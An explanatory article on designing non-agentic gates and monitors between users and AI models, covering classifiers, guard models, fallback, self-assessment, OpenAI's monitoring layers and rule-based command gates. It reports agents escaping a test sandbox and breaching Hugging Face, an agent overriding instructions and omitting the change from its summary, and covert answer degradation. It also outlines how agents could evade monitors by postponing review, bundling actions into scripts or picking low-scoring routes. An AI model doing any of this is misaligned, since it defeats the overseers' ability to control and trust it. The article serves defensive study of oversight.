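# Non-agentic gates between users and AI models: how to design them and whether to let them learn

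## What a gate between a user and an AI model is

A gate is a component between a user and an AI model that controls what passes between them. It receives the user's request before the model does, or the model's answer before the user does, and allows the text, blocks it, redirects it or flags it for a person to review. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. Increasingly they work as agents, running commands, sending messages and changing files on a user's behalf. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the training. A gate adds a check outside the model. Vendors sell gates under names such as guardrails, rails and content filters.

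A non-agentic gate has no goals of its own, so it does not choose its verdicts to bring about an outcome. Designers want this property because a gate with its own goals would itself need to be guarded against. They must also decide whether to let the gate keep learning from the traffic it handles. Learning can help it keep up with changes in slang, attacks and the models themselves, but it may also lead the gate to apply a policy that nobody approved.

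### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant to find a hotel in Lisbon and book it. The model receives the request, calls a search tool and reads the web page that the tool returns. It then proposes a second call, to a booking service with the user's card details, and finally writes a confirmation. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points on this path where a gate can act: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* divides the path a little differently, with separate checks on retrieved documents and on the course of a conversation over several turns. Checks on input and output are the most common.

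A gate receives different text at each of these points. If the hotel's web page contains a planted instruction to send the user's passport number to some address, a gate on the input never receives that instruction, and a gate on the output may receive only a polite confirmation. The attack enters through the tool response, and the tool call is the last point at which a gate can block it before anything happens outside the conversation.

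### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The simplest gate matches text against a list of forbidden words. Most others contain a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an input is to belong to a category such as "harmful". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one of the smallest, a linear probe. As a language model processes a text, it turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, x. The probe holds one learned list of weights, w, multiplies it into each of the n lists and takes the average:

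score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

A guard model is a much larger classifier, a language model that reads the exchange, often along with a policy in plain language, and writes a judgement. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), the guard model reads the prompt before the protected model does and produces a line such as "Safety: Unsafe; Category: Violence". A fixed text-matching rule then extracts one of three labels (safe, unsafe or controversial), so variations in the guard's phrasing do not affect whatever acts on the label.

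A gate that scores exchanges needs a threshold, the value above which it acts. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.79 goes through. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the gate treats as harmful, and a missed harm is a harmful exchange that it lets through. For a given classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed harms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares systems at the same false positive rate. It sets each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use, and then counts how many attacks succeed. If a service handles a million harmless conversations, that rate means about a thousand refusals.

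Better classifiers reduce both errors but probably can't eliminate both. *Kairos* (2026), a security design for agents, attributes the difficulty to the limited information available to a monitor. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended, and nobody can write down the intention in advance. A monitor that can only approve or refuse will therefore block some legitimate work or let through some attacks.

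### What makes a gate non-agentic

In *Introducing LawZero*, Yoshua Bengio describes the ideal gate as an AI with no agency, memory or state that rejects an agent's proposed action if harm is likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a fuller account, dividing agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. A gate needs some intelligence to judge anything, so that leaves a reviewer to check its affordances, its goal-directedness, and whether it keeps memory or state.

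One question is whether training rewarded the gate for the consequences of its verdicts. A classifier trained only to assign high probability to the correct labels has no goal in this sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a classifier does have a preference if its training artificially counts one class double. Most gate designers want some asymmetry, because they think letting a weapon recipe through is far worse than blocking a chemist's legitimate request. They can keep the preference out of the classifier by training it for accuracy alone and building the asymmetry into the threshold, a single number that anyone can read and dispute.

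Memory between decisions also matters, because a system that pursues a goal over time has to store the goal somewhere. The same work requires that two identical queries give identical results. A gate can still judge a long conversation if it receives the conversation as input and keeps no memory of earlier decisions.

The last thing to check is whether the gate can do anything besides return its verdict, such as run a search, send a message or edit a file.

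*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent that can be tested by experiment: a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing, if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the square it aims for with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.30, and a mouse that has learned of the change will aim left. A second experiment removes the effect of the mouse's choice on where it lands. If the mouse's rule then stops responding to where the cheese is likely to be, it had been responding in order to get the cheese.

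A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. By that reasoning, a frozen classifier is not an agent, but the classifier together with the team that keeps revising it is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

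A gate that forecasts harm will pass an action once the action becomes harmless, so a mechanical reading of the definition would make the gate an agent whose goal is avoiding harm. Designers want to exclude only gates whose scores depend on the effects those scores will have. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes predicting consequences from choosing predictions for their consequences, and it leaves the decision to block to explicit code that people can audit.

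Four common kinds of gate fall at different places on the scale:

| Gate | Reward for consequences | Memory between decisions | Reach beyond the verdict | Would adapt if its verdicts had other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | None | None | None | No |
| Frozen classifier | None, if training only matched labels | None | None | No |
| Reasoning guard model | Possible, from the training of the underlying language model | None, if each case starts afresh | None | Possibly, if its prompt describes the effects |
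| Tool-using monitor | Possible, for the same reason | Often, at least during an inquiry | Yes | More likely, since it can discover the effects |

It is hard to say whether a guard model is non-agentic. *RealGuard* (2026) separates guard models that output a label directly from those that write a rationale first. *OmniGuard* (2025) is an example of a guard that reasons. Given an input and a policy, it returns a safe-or-unsafe judgement, the categories violated and a written critique. Although this output is only a verdict, a chat model usually acquires some goal-directedness from instruction tuning and training on human feedback, and a guard built on one may inherit it. Freezing the weights doesn't quite make the guard non-agentic either, because a language model can learn from its prompt that the world has changed. A reviewer could test for this by submitting the same request twice, adding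 to one copy that a block will lead to the guard's replacement. If the verdict changes, the guard is not fully non-agentic.

*Tether* (2026) reports that many production systems already use a reviewer of this general kind, a second language model that checks an agent's proposed commands before they run. If that second model is also given a command line so that it can investigate, it is much closer to being an agent.

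### A gate without goals beside a model with goals

Checking only the gate for agency may miss agency in the larger system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a standard reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will earn and an "actor" takes the action with the best prediction. The actor only follows the critic's predictions, and the critic is optimised only for accurate prediction. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the two together steer towards reward. A gate can play the critic's role if a model can see its verdicts and resubmit variations until one passes. The pair is then running a search guided by those verdicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a starker case, in which a user repeatedly asks a non-agentic predictor what an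 agent would do next and has a script carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using their predictor inside an agentic system.

Still, a model that cannot act without a gate's permission can do less than the same model alone, and a gate that can only refuse has few ways to cause a catastrophe. How much this helps depends on whether the model can adapt to the gate. Kenton and colleagues also examine agents whose actions a human may override, and find that such an agent generally does worse if it ignores the information it has about the override. A capable model with information about its gate has the same reason to take the gate into account.

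So the gate's lack of goals protects against one failure, the gate itself working to let harm through. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many false all-clears, consistent with one another across many queries. A scorer without goals would not produce such a pattern deliberately, and they argue that training is unlikely to produce it by accident. Their guarantee excludes unintended, uncoordinated mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. These are large exclusions, because an attacker can search for a gate's scattered mistakes and coordinate them by using them in a useful order.

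### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers have long studied what else a gate needs. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, on how people with different clearances could share one computer when some of them might be malicious. His central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, program or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete.

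Anderson showed how a real system, a Honeywell machine of the time, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. Attack exercises could not substitute for verification because, as Anderson observed, when testers fail to break in, one knows only that the system's security is unknown.

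Modern gates can break the same rules. In one of Microsoft's own examples, an agent's gate settings fully replace those of the underlying model. The agent's settings include no violence check for tool calls or tool responses, so neither is scanned for violence. *Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where the agent declares its tool calls can check only what the agent declares. The monitor in *Kairos* sits lower down, where data enters and leaves the machine.

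A gate that reads language is even harder to protect from tampering. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* argues that a language model cannot enforce its own rules, because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text and a document can override the instructions. It proposes a small policy engine outside the model. The same argument applies to a guard model, which also reads the attacker's text.

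*Agenra* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls with a small core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, but it cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) assesses its own gate against Anderson's requirements and reports that it is only partly tamper-proof. It also reports that the part small enough to verify only matches surface syntax, so an adversary can get around it. Anderson's monitor could check a list of permissions, but no list can settle whether a question about toxins comes from a student or a poisoner. The classifiers that can make a fair guess are far too large to verify in his sense.

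### What it means for a gate to learn

Users can also tamper with a gate that updates itself from its traffic, because what they send can change it. But people use "learning" for three different practices. A developer may train a classifier once, before release, and never change it again. A developer may retrain it from time to time, with people testing and approving each new version. Or the gate may continuously change how it makes decisions based on its traffic, without anyone approving each change. The first two practices produce a locked gate, whose rules and weights stay fixed between approved releases, and only the third produces a learning gate.

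Two borderline cases cause confusion. Even with frozen weights, a guard model that writes notes on past cases and consults them later is a learning gate, because its verdicts change without a release. A developer can also reward a gate for its consequences through approved releases, by picking whichever version led to the outcomes the developer liked best in deployment. Bengio and colleagues forbid that kind of selection and allow what happened after deployment to be used only as recorded observations in the dataset for a later training run.

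The case for letting a gate learn rests on input drift, which is change in the traffic or the world that makes a fixed gate less accurate, such as a new street name for a drug, a new style of jailbreak, or a new model behind the gate with abilities the old one lacked. The case against rests on gate drift, which is change in the gate itself that moves its decisions away from the policy it was given. To tell the two apart, an operator can keep a fixed set of past requests, with verdicts that people have confirmed under the policy, and run it through the gate every week. If the gate starts getting those requests wrong, it has drifted. If it still gets them right but makes more errors on new traffic, the cause is probably input drift. Because a locked gate doesn't change between releases, it will pass the weekly test until its next release, even if it handles new requests badly.

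## Where the gate sits and what it does when it objects

A gate's position limits what it can catch and affects how long the user waits. Six positions are common:

| Position | What the gate receives | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request | The check itself, or almost nothing if the model starts at the same time | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Finished answer | The full answer | Writing the whole answer, plus the check | What the user meant, and anything the model's tools have already done |
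| Streaming answer | The answer so far | A fraction of a second, if the check keeps pace | Harm that becomes clear only after the user has read part of it |
| Whole exchange | Prompt and answer together, often with earlier turns | As for an answer, with more text to read | Harm spread over separate conversations or accounts |
| Tool call | The proposed action and its details | One check per action | Harmful text that involves no tool |
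| Proxy in front of several models | Prompts and answers for all of them | An extra network step, plus the check | The models' internal activity, and traffic that goes round the proxy |

A check on the prompt can save money, because a blocked request never reaches the model. But if it reads one prompt at a time, it does little about conversations in which no single message looks harmful. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

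Checking the finished answer removes the need to guess what the model will write, but the wait can be long. If an answer takes twelve seconds to write and half a second to check, the user looks at an empty screen for twelve and a half seconds instead of starting to read almost at once. Checking the answer as it streams and releasing each passage once it passes shortens the wait, but the gate then has to judge fragments. The opening of a history of nerve agents may look much like the opening of a recipe for one, and if the gate keeps releasing text until the evidence is clearer, the user may already have copied the dangerous part. Scoring an answer thirty times instead of once also gives the gate more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

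A gate can detect some harms only by reading the prompt and answer together. If a user says that "the cake" will stand for a nerve agent and then asks for the recipe, the answer alone looks like an odd baking recipe, and the prompt alone doesn't show whether the model complied. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads both, while the Gemini probes read only the prompt.

With agents, the timing of the check matters too. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the groups found the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. A gate on every tool call prevents this, but if it takes half a second per call, it adds more than three minutes to a job with 400 calls.

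A company that uses several developers' models can put one gate in front of all of them. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao describes a gate of this kind from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It is a proxy that passes traffic between a customer's application and providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and it checks prompts, answers or both with Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta. The customer chooses whether to ignore, flag or block content in each category of harm. In Liao's example, a user asks how to steal company data undetected, Llama Guard assigns the prompt to "Non-Violent Crimes", and the prompt never reaches OpenAI's model.

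A proxy outside the provider is attractive because it can apply a single policy to models whose built-in refusals differ. But it normally has no access to the model's internal activity, so it can't use probes. If one team's application calls a provider directly, the gate also fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke it.

### What can follow a flag

Refusing is the easiest response to build, and it stops the harm if the gate is right, but it can still be the wrong response. Ryan reports advice from Anthropic that simply declining to engage with someone in crisis is a failure. Anthropic runs a classifier that checks Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and, when it finds them, directs the user to support.

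Rewriting suits cases where the gate can remove the harmful part without damaging the rest. For example, it can replace a Social Security number with a placeholder before the prompt leaves the company, and the model can usually still complete the task. Removing one step from a chemistry protocol is riskier, since a legitimate chemist may follow the incomplete version.

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's ability more than from the topic. A weaker model can explain how a common kind of software flaw works without being able to find a new one in a widely used browser. If the weaker model can also provide enough information to do serious harm, the gate has to refuse the request.

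A gate can also escalate whatever it flags to a person or to a check that uses more compute. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and flags 5% of traffic, and the second uses 20 units. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per exchange, a tenth of what running the second check on everything would use. The weakness is that anything the first check misses never reaches the second.

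The last option is to record the flag and do nothing else for the moment. Harm gets through, but a false positive interrupts nobody's work. OpenAI has another reason to do this during training. If training lowers a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training.

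### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used fallback on a large scale when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers because of its hacking ability. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time this happens.

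For many tasks the user loses little. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with the fallback in place, scored only four points above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The gap is presumably much wider in hacking, by design. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable made no progress on cyberattack tasks behind its classifiers. But Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked requests outright, and it did not try to evade the safeguards, so the results don't measure how much help an attacker could get from the fallback model.

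Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. It reported that, on average, under 5% of sessions had any fallback. That figure doesn't separate false positives from real threats, and it averages over very different users. Because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a working biologist would have run into the fallback constantly, while a novelist would rarely have seen it.

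Anthropic had also planned a different response to prompts that appeared to target the development of frontier language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic would subtly degrade the answers, and users would not be able to see that it had done so. The plan was on page 13 of the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, but not in the launch post. The article infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

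Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, immediately called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics objected that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Lambert also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned. Late the following evening, Anthropic dropped the hidden measure. It would instead send requests for help with training frontier models to Opus 4.8 and tell users.

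A serious argument for silently giving a worse answer is that a refusal tells an attacker the attempt has failed, and the attacker can then vary the wording until something passes. A quietly worse answer reveals much less. But a well-funded rival can run the same request through several models and compare the results, while a student with one project and one subscription probably can't. Silence is therefore likely to mislead the student for longer than the rival, which is the opposite of what Anthropic wanted.

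Silence also hides the gate's mistakes from the people best placed to report them. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", which triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The writer could spot the error because the fallback was visible. If Anthropic had secretly degraded the answer, he would have received a slightly poor account of protein and might have blamed the model. A hidden false positive can also affect other people's work, for instance when a researcher publishes a benchmark score without knowing that the gate weakened some of the answers.

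A developer can tell the user that a weaker model answered, but withhold the score and the phrase that triggered the switch. This deceives no one and keeps some of the benefit of switching models silently, because an attacker learns that the attempt failed but not why.

Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to US export controls. It reports that Opus 4.8 remained the visible fallback, but that the restored model had stricter filters for coding and cybersecurity, which could catch ordinary debugging. It also cites a benchmark on which the restored model scored about ten points lower than in June. The gate therefore became stricter despite Anthropic's stated aim of reducing false positives.

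Suspicion of hidden measures continued in November 2026, when developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts the accusations and Anthropic's denial. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. One accuser, a pixel artist, compared an image model that Claude had helped build with one built using Google's Gemini. Another, the head of the dating company Keeper, had asked a Gemini model the leading question of whether Claude had sabotaged his code.

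Keeper says its logs show that its machine-learning lead asked Claude to keep every preference about looks that members listed unless it hurt accuracy. A helper agent labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved it, another added skin tone to the shelved traits, and a later summary for Keeper's leaders left out the change to skin tone. This looks more like an agent overruling its instructions and reporting badly than like a gate at work. But a customer can't easily tell the two apart, and Anthropic's denial is harder to accept because Anthropic had planned to degrade answers in secret five months earlier.

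### Self-assessment: flagging without blocking

Anthropic also runs a check that never changes the answer, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a brief instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

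The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory. For the assessment, it only has to process the short instruction and generate a few words. A separate guard model would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

Business Today reports that the system has run since June 2026, covers a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5. Users don't see the assessments. The system passes flagged conversations on for investigation, and Anthropic relies on its other safeguards to block harmful requests as they arrive. The system is silent, as the abandoned plan for Fable would have been, but unlike that plan it leaves the model's answer unchanged. Users may reasonably object to the monitoring, since Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

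On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a guard model that uses more computing power, so the percentages measure agreement between two AI systems and leave out any harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues probably measured the 1% against the same classifier, in which case real misuse that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive. They report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified.

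A 1% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a gate that blocks. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would catch 780 of them but would also wrongly flag about 10,000 of the other 999,000, so only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. That may be acceptable in a system that sorts cases for review and uses a priority score to put the worst first.

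The main objection to self-assessment is that the model is checking its own work. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the model that read the persuasive text also has to judge it. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users deliberately try to bypass it. The 78% figure doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers all the conversations the stronger classifier flagged, and many of those may have involved no attempt to deceive the model. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-checks with fixed controls that nothing the model says can change.

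Self-assessment also fits poorly with the idea of a gate without goals, because the assessor is Claude itself, with whatever goal-directedness its training produced. A model with a goal of concealing its own conduct could use self-assessment to do so. Anthropic uses the method to look for misuse by people, where this risk matters less than it would in a check on the model's own behaviour.

### OpenAI's four layers

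OpenAI built a monitoring system for the second purpose, to catch agents that deceive, act without permission or manipulate their tests. It expanded the system after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

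According to NDTV Profit, which gives the fullest account of the probes, OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. To find what they miss, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the second layer, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. This partly fixes the usual weakness of escalation, which is that later layers never see what the first one misses. It works better for common kinds of misconduct than for rare ones, since a single missed incident has only a one in twenty chance of being sampled. OpenAI's most sensitive traffic, including its frontier training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer.

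The third layer is an agent that reconstructs what happened and can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, the fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs and information from past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person. By the tests in the previous section, the probes are about as non-agentic as a gate can be, while the last two layers can do far more than return a verdict. In exchange, OpenAI gets an investigator that can check the network logs, whereas a reviewer that reads only the transcript has to rely on the monitored agent's account of its actions.

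OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That incident prompted the system's expansion, so a case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An agent can still do a lot in 18 minutes, and a gate that has to approve each action before it runs would prevent the agent from acting unchecked during that time.

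### When the gate itself breaks

Any gate will sometimes crash, time out or receive a request too long for it to read. The gate fails open if traffic then continues unchecked, and fails closed if traffic stops. An attacker who can crash the gate can send the model unchecked requests if it fails open, or take the whole service down if it fails closed. A designer can choose between the two separately for each action. The travel assistant could go on answering questions about Lisbon while its gate is down, but it should stop charging cards.

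Gates also fail open because of a setting or an oversight, and these failures are harder to notice than crashes because they produce no error message. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed. About 50,000 people hired through outside vendors had access to Claude with a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. These contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts for misuse, which it did with another Claude model.

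OpenAI's monitoring had similar gaps. Diario TI reports that the company's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the system that preceded the expansion and found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found that the software making the request controlled two settings that switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

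Developers usually answer such worries by adding layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. This holds only if the layers don't fail together. Anthropic's contractor setting disabled both layers, the block and the record, at the same time. An operator can catch this kind of failure by regularly testing every route users have with a harmless request that the gate should flag, and checking that the request is both blocked and recorded.

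Human review can also fail open if nobody reads an alert. Because of false alarms, OpenAI alerts responders at any hour only for frontier training. Alerts for most other traffic go out during working hours, and those for internal use of its coding agent are switched off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The system would then fail closed, so an unanswered false alarm at night would halt legitimate work until somebody woke up.

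## Gates that apply fixed rules or demand a proof

No wording can persuade ordinary code to ignore its written rules, which is a great advantage in a gate. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that an agent needs a gate of this kind if it reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. Training can make planted instructions less likely to work on a model or a guard model, but it can't guarantee that they never will, because both models read them in the same stream as legitimate instructions. An attack that works 5% of the time is still a serious problem if one success gives away a password.

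### The Command Gate

Bhattarai and Vu propose a Command Gate, which they define by four things: a finite set of action types, a type for each parameter, a set of policy predicates (conditions that are either true or false) and an authorization function σ:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity and the data's labels. The model proposes an action from the set but never calls a tool itself. Code that contains no language model computes σ, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into a real tool call.

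Suppose a shop gives its support assistant four actions: look up an order, refund an order, reply to the customer, and pass the case to a person. A refund takes an order number and an amount in pounds. The shop requires that the order belong to the logged-in customer and that the refund not exceed what the customer paid. A customer who paid £80 for a lamp writes that the manager has approved £800 in compensation. The message leads the model to propose a refund of £800 on order 4471. The gate looks up the order in the shop's records, finds that the customer paid £80, and returns deny. The claim about the manager is not an input to σ, so it can't affect the decision, however convincing it is.

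The customer then asks for £80 because the lamp arrived broken. The gate allows this whether or not the lamp is broken, since the records don't show its condition. The shop could add a "reason" parameter and allow refunds only for damage. But the model would fill in the reason after reading the customer's account, so a customer who lies convincingly would still get the money.

Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee, Theorem 4.1, assumes that σ is implemented correctly, meaning that it is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action. Under that assumption, no sequence of model outputs can make the system carry out an action that is outside the set or for which σ returns deny.

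The theorem is true almost by definition. If every action has to pass σ, and the system carries out only what σ allows, then the system never carries out what σ denies. The only difficulty is meeting that condition, and a system can meet it without a sensible policy, for example with a σ that allows every refund of any size.

The system around σ has to work correctly too. Bhattarai and Vu list the parts that people must be able to trust: the parser, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks where they flow, the adapters and the audit log. Suppose σ correctly approves a refund of £80, but the adapter converts it to 8,000 pence for a payment service that expects pounds. The customer then receives £8,000.

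Labels are probably the hardest part to get right. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a PDF contains hidden instructions for a research assistant to email a private key to an attacker. The gate denies the email because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it. That works for a key copied from a file, but a model can also paraphrase a confidential report, and then the gate needs a way to trace the new sentences back to the report. It can treat everything the model writes after opening the report as confidential, which is safe but soon blocks ordinary work. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge the problem and suggest an explicit, logged step for declassifying material. They set targets for a working system, including no forbidden actions and wrongful blocks on fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks, but they report no test.

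Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, tested a rule-based gate called Arbiter-K on two agent frameworks. Arbiter-K labels each proposed instruction for confidentiality, trustworthiness and risk, tracks which earlier data the instruction depends on, and then applies fixed rules. For example, one rule blocks instructions that combine high confidentiality with low trustworthiness, such as a command that reads a computer's password file and sends it to an outside server. The frameworks' own safeguards stopped less than 9% of unsafe operations, while Arbiter-K stopped between 76% and 95%. It wrongly stopped under 6% of harmless operations on NanoBot, one of the two frameworks.

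Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so the 5% to 24% that got through probably had the wrong labels or were not covered by any rule. Theorem 4.1 does not rule out any of these misses.

### Rules about sequences of steps

The shop's refund rule compares each refund with what the customer paid but ignores earlier refunds, so the customer can ask for £80 again the next day and get it. Each refund is acceptable on its own, but the shop didn't intend to allow one after another.

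Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that most of the violations companies worry about have this form. An agent that reads a customer database has done nothing wrong, and neither has an agent that emails someone outside the company. An agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the database. Access control can't tell these cases apart, because it considers only who is acting and what type of action they propose. Kaptein and colleagues therefore make each policy a function of the history as well:

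π(agent, steps so far, proposed step, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1

The number is meant to be the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. The shared state holds facts that no single agent's history contains. For example, a bank may have one agent working for its advisers and another for its traders. It may need the shared state to keep the advisers' knowledge of a pending deal from reaching the traders when neither agent breaks a rule alone.

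The gate can keep a few running values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, whether a person has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken, so it doesn't have to reread thousands of steps each time. The shop needs only one running total per order.

The rule takes these values as inputs and keeps no memory of its own, so an auditor who supplies the same history and shared state will get the same verdict. Kaptein and colleagues require this because otherwise nobody could check the gate's log.

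Combining several policies is less straightforward. Kaptein and colleagues use the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale that ends at 5, and now proposes sending an external email. The policy against leaks returns 3/5 = 0.6. The agent has also used 40 of its 100 permitted steps, so the policy on length returns 0.4. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76, so the email is rated more dangerous because the job has been long. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would block on its own.

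The result is a real probability only if each score is accurate and the violations are independent. Neither condition is likely to hold at present. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores only indicate severity, and that policies in large sets may interact badly. They expect most rules in practice to be simple yes-or-no conditions, which avoid the problem.

Even a yes-or-no rule about an agent's earlier steps needs careful wording. One example rule blocks a high-risk agent from acting outside the company unless a human approval appears among those steps. Read literally, the rule would allow an email at step 40 because a human approved a different email, to a different person, at step 3. The rule should require approval of the particular message being sent.

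Kaptein and colleagues also name two ways an agent could get around a path policy. An agent that can write code may put several actions into one script, which the gate treats as a single step. An agent that knows its own scores could plan a route on which every step scores low. Writing in March 2026, they thought current agents had little reason to do this, but that assumption was already fragile. In July, OpenAI's agents were working together to get out of a test environment. The framework is also untested, as the paper contains no experiments. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind.

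### A gatekeeper that demands a proof

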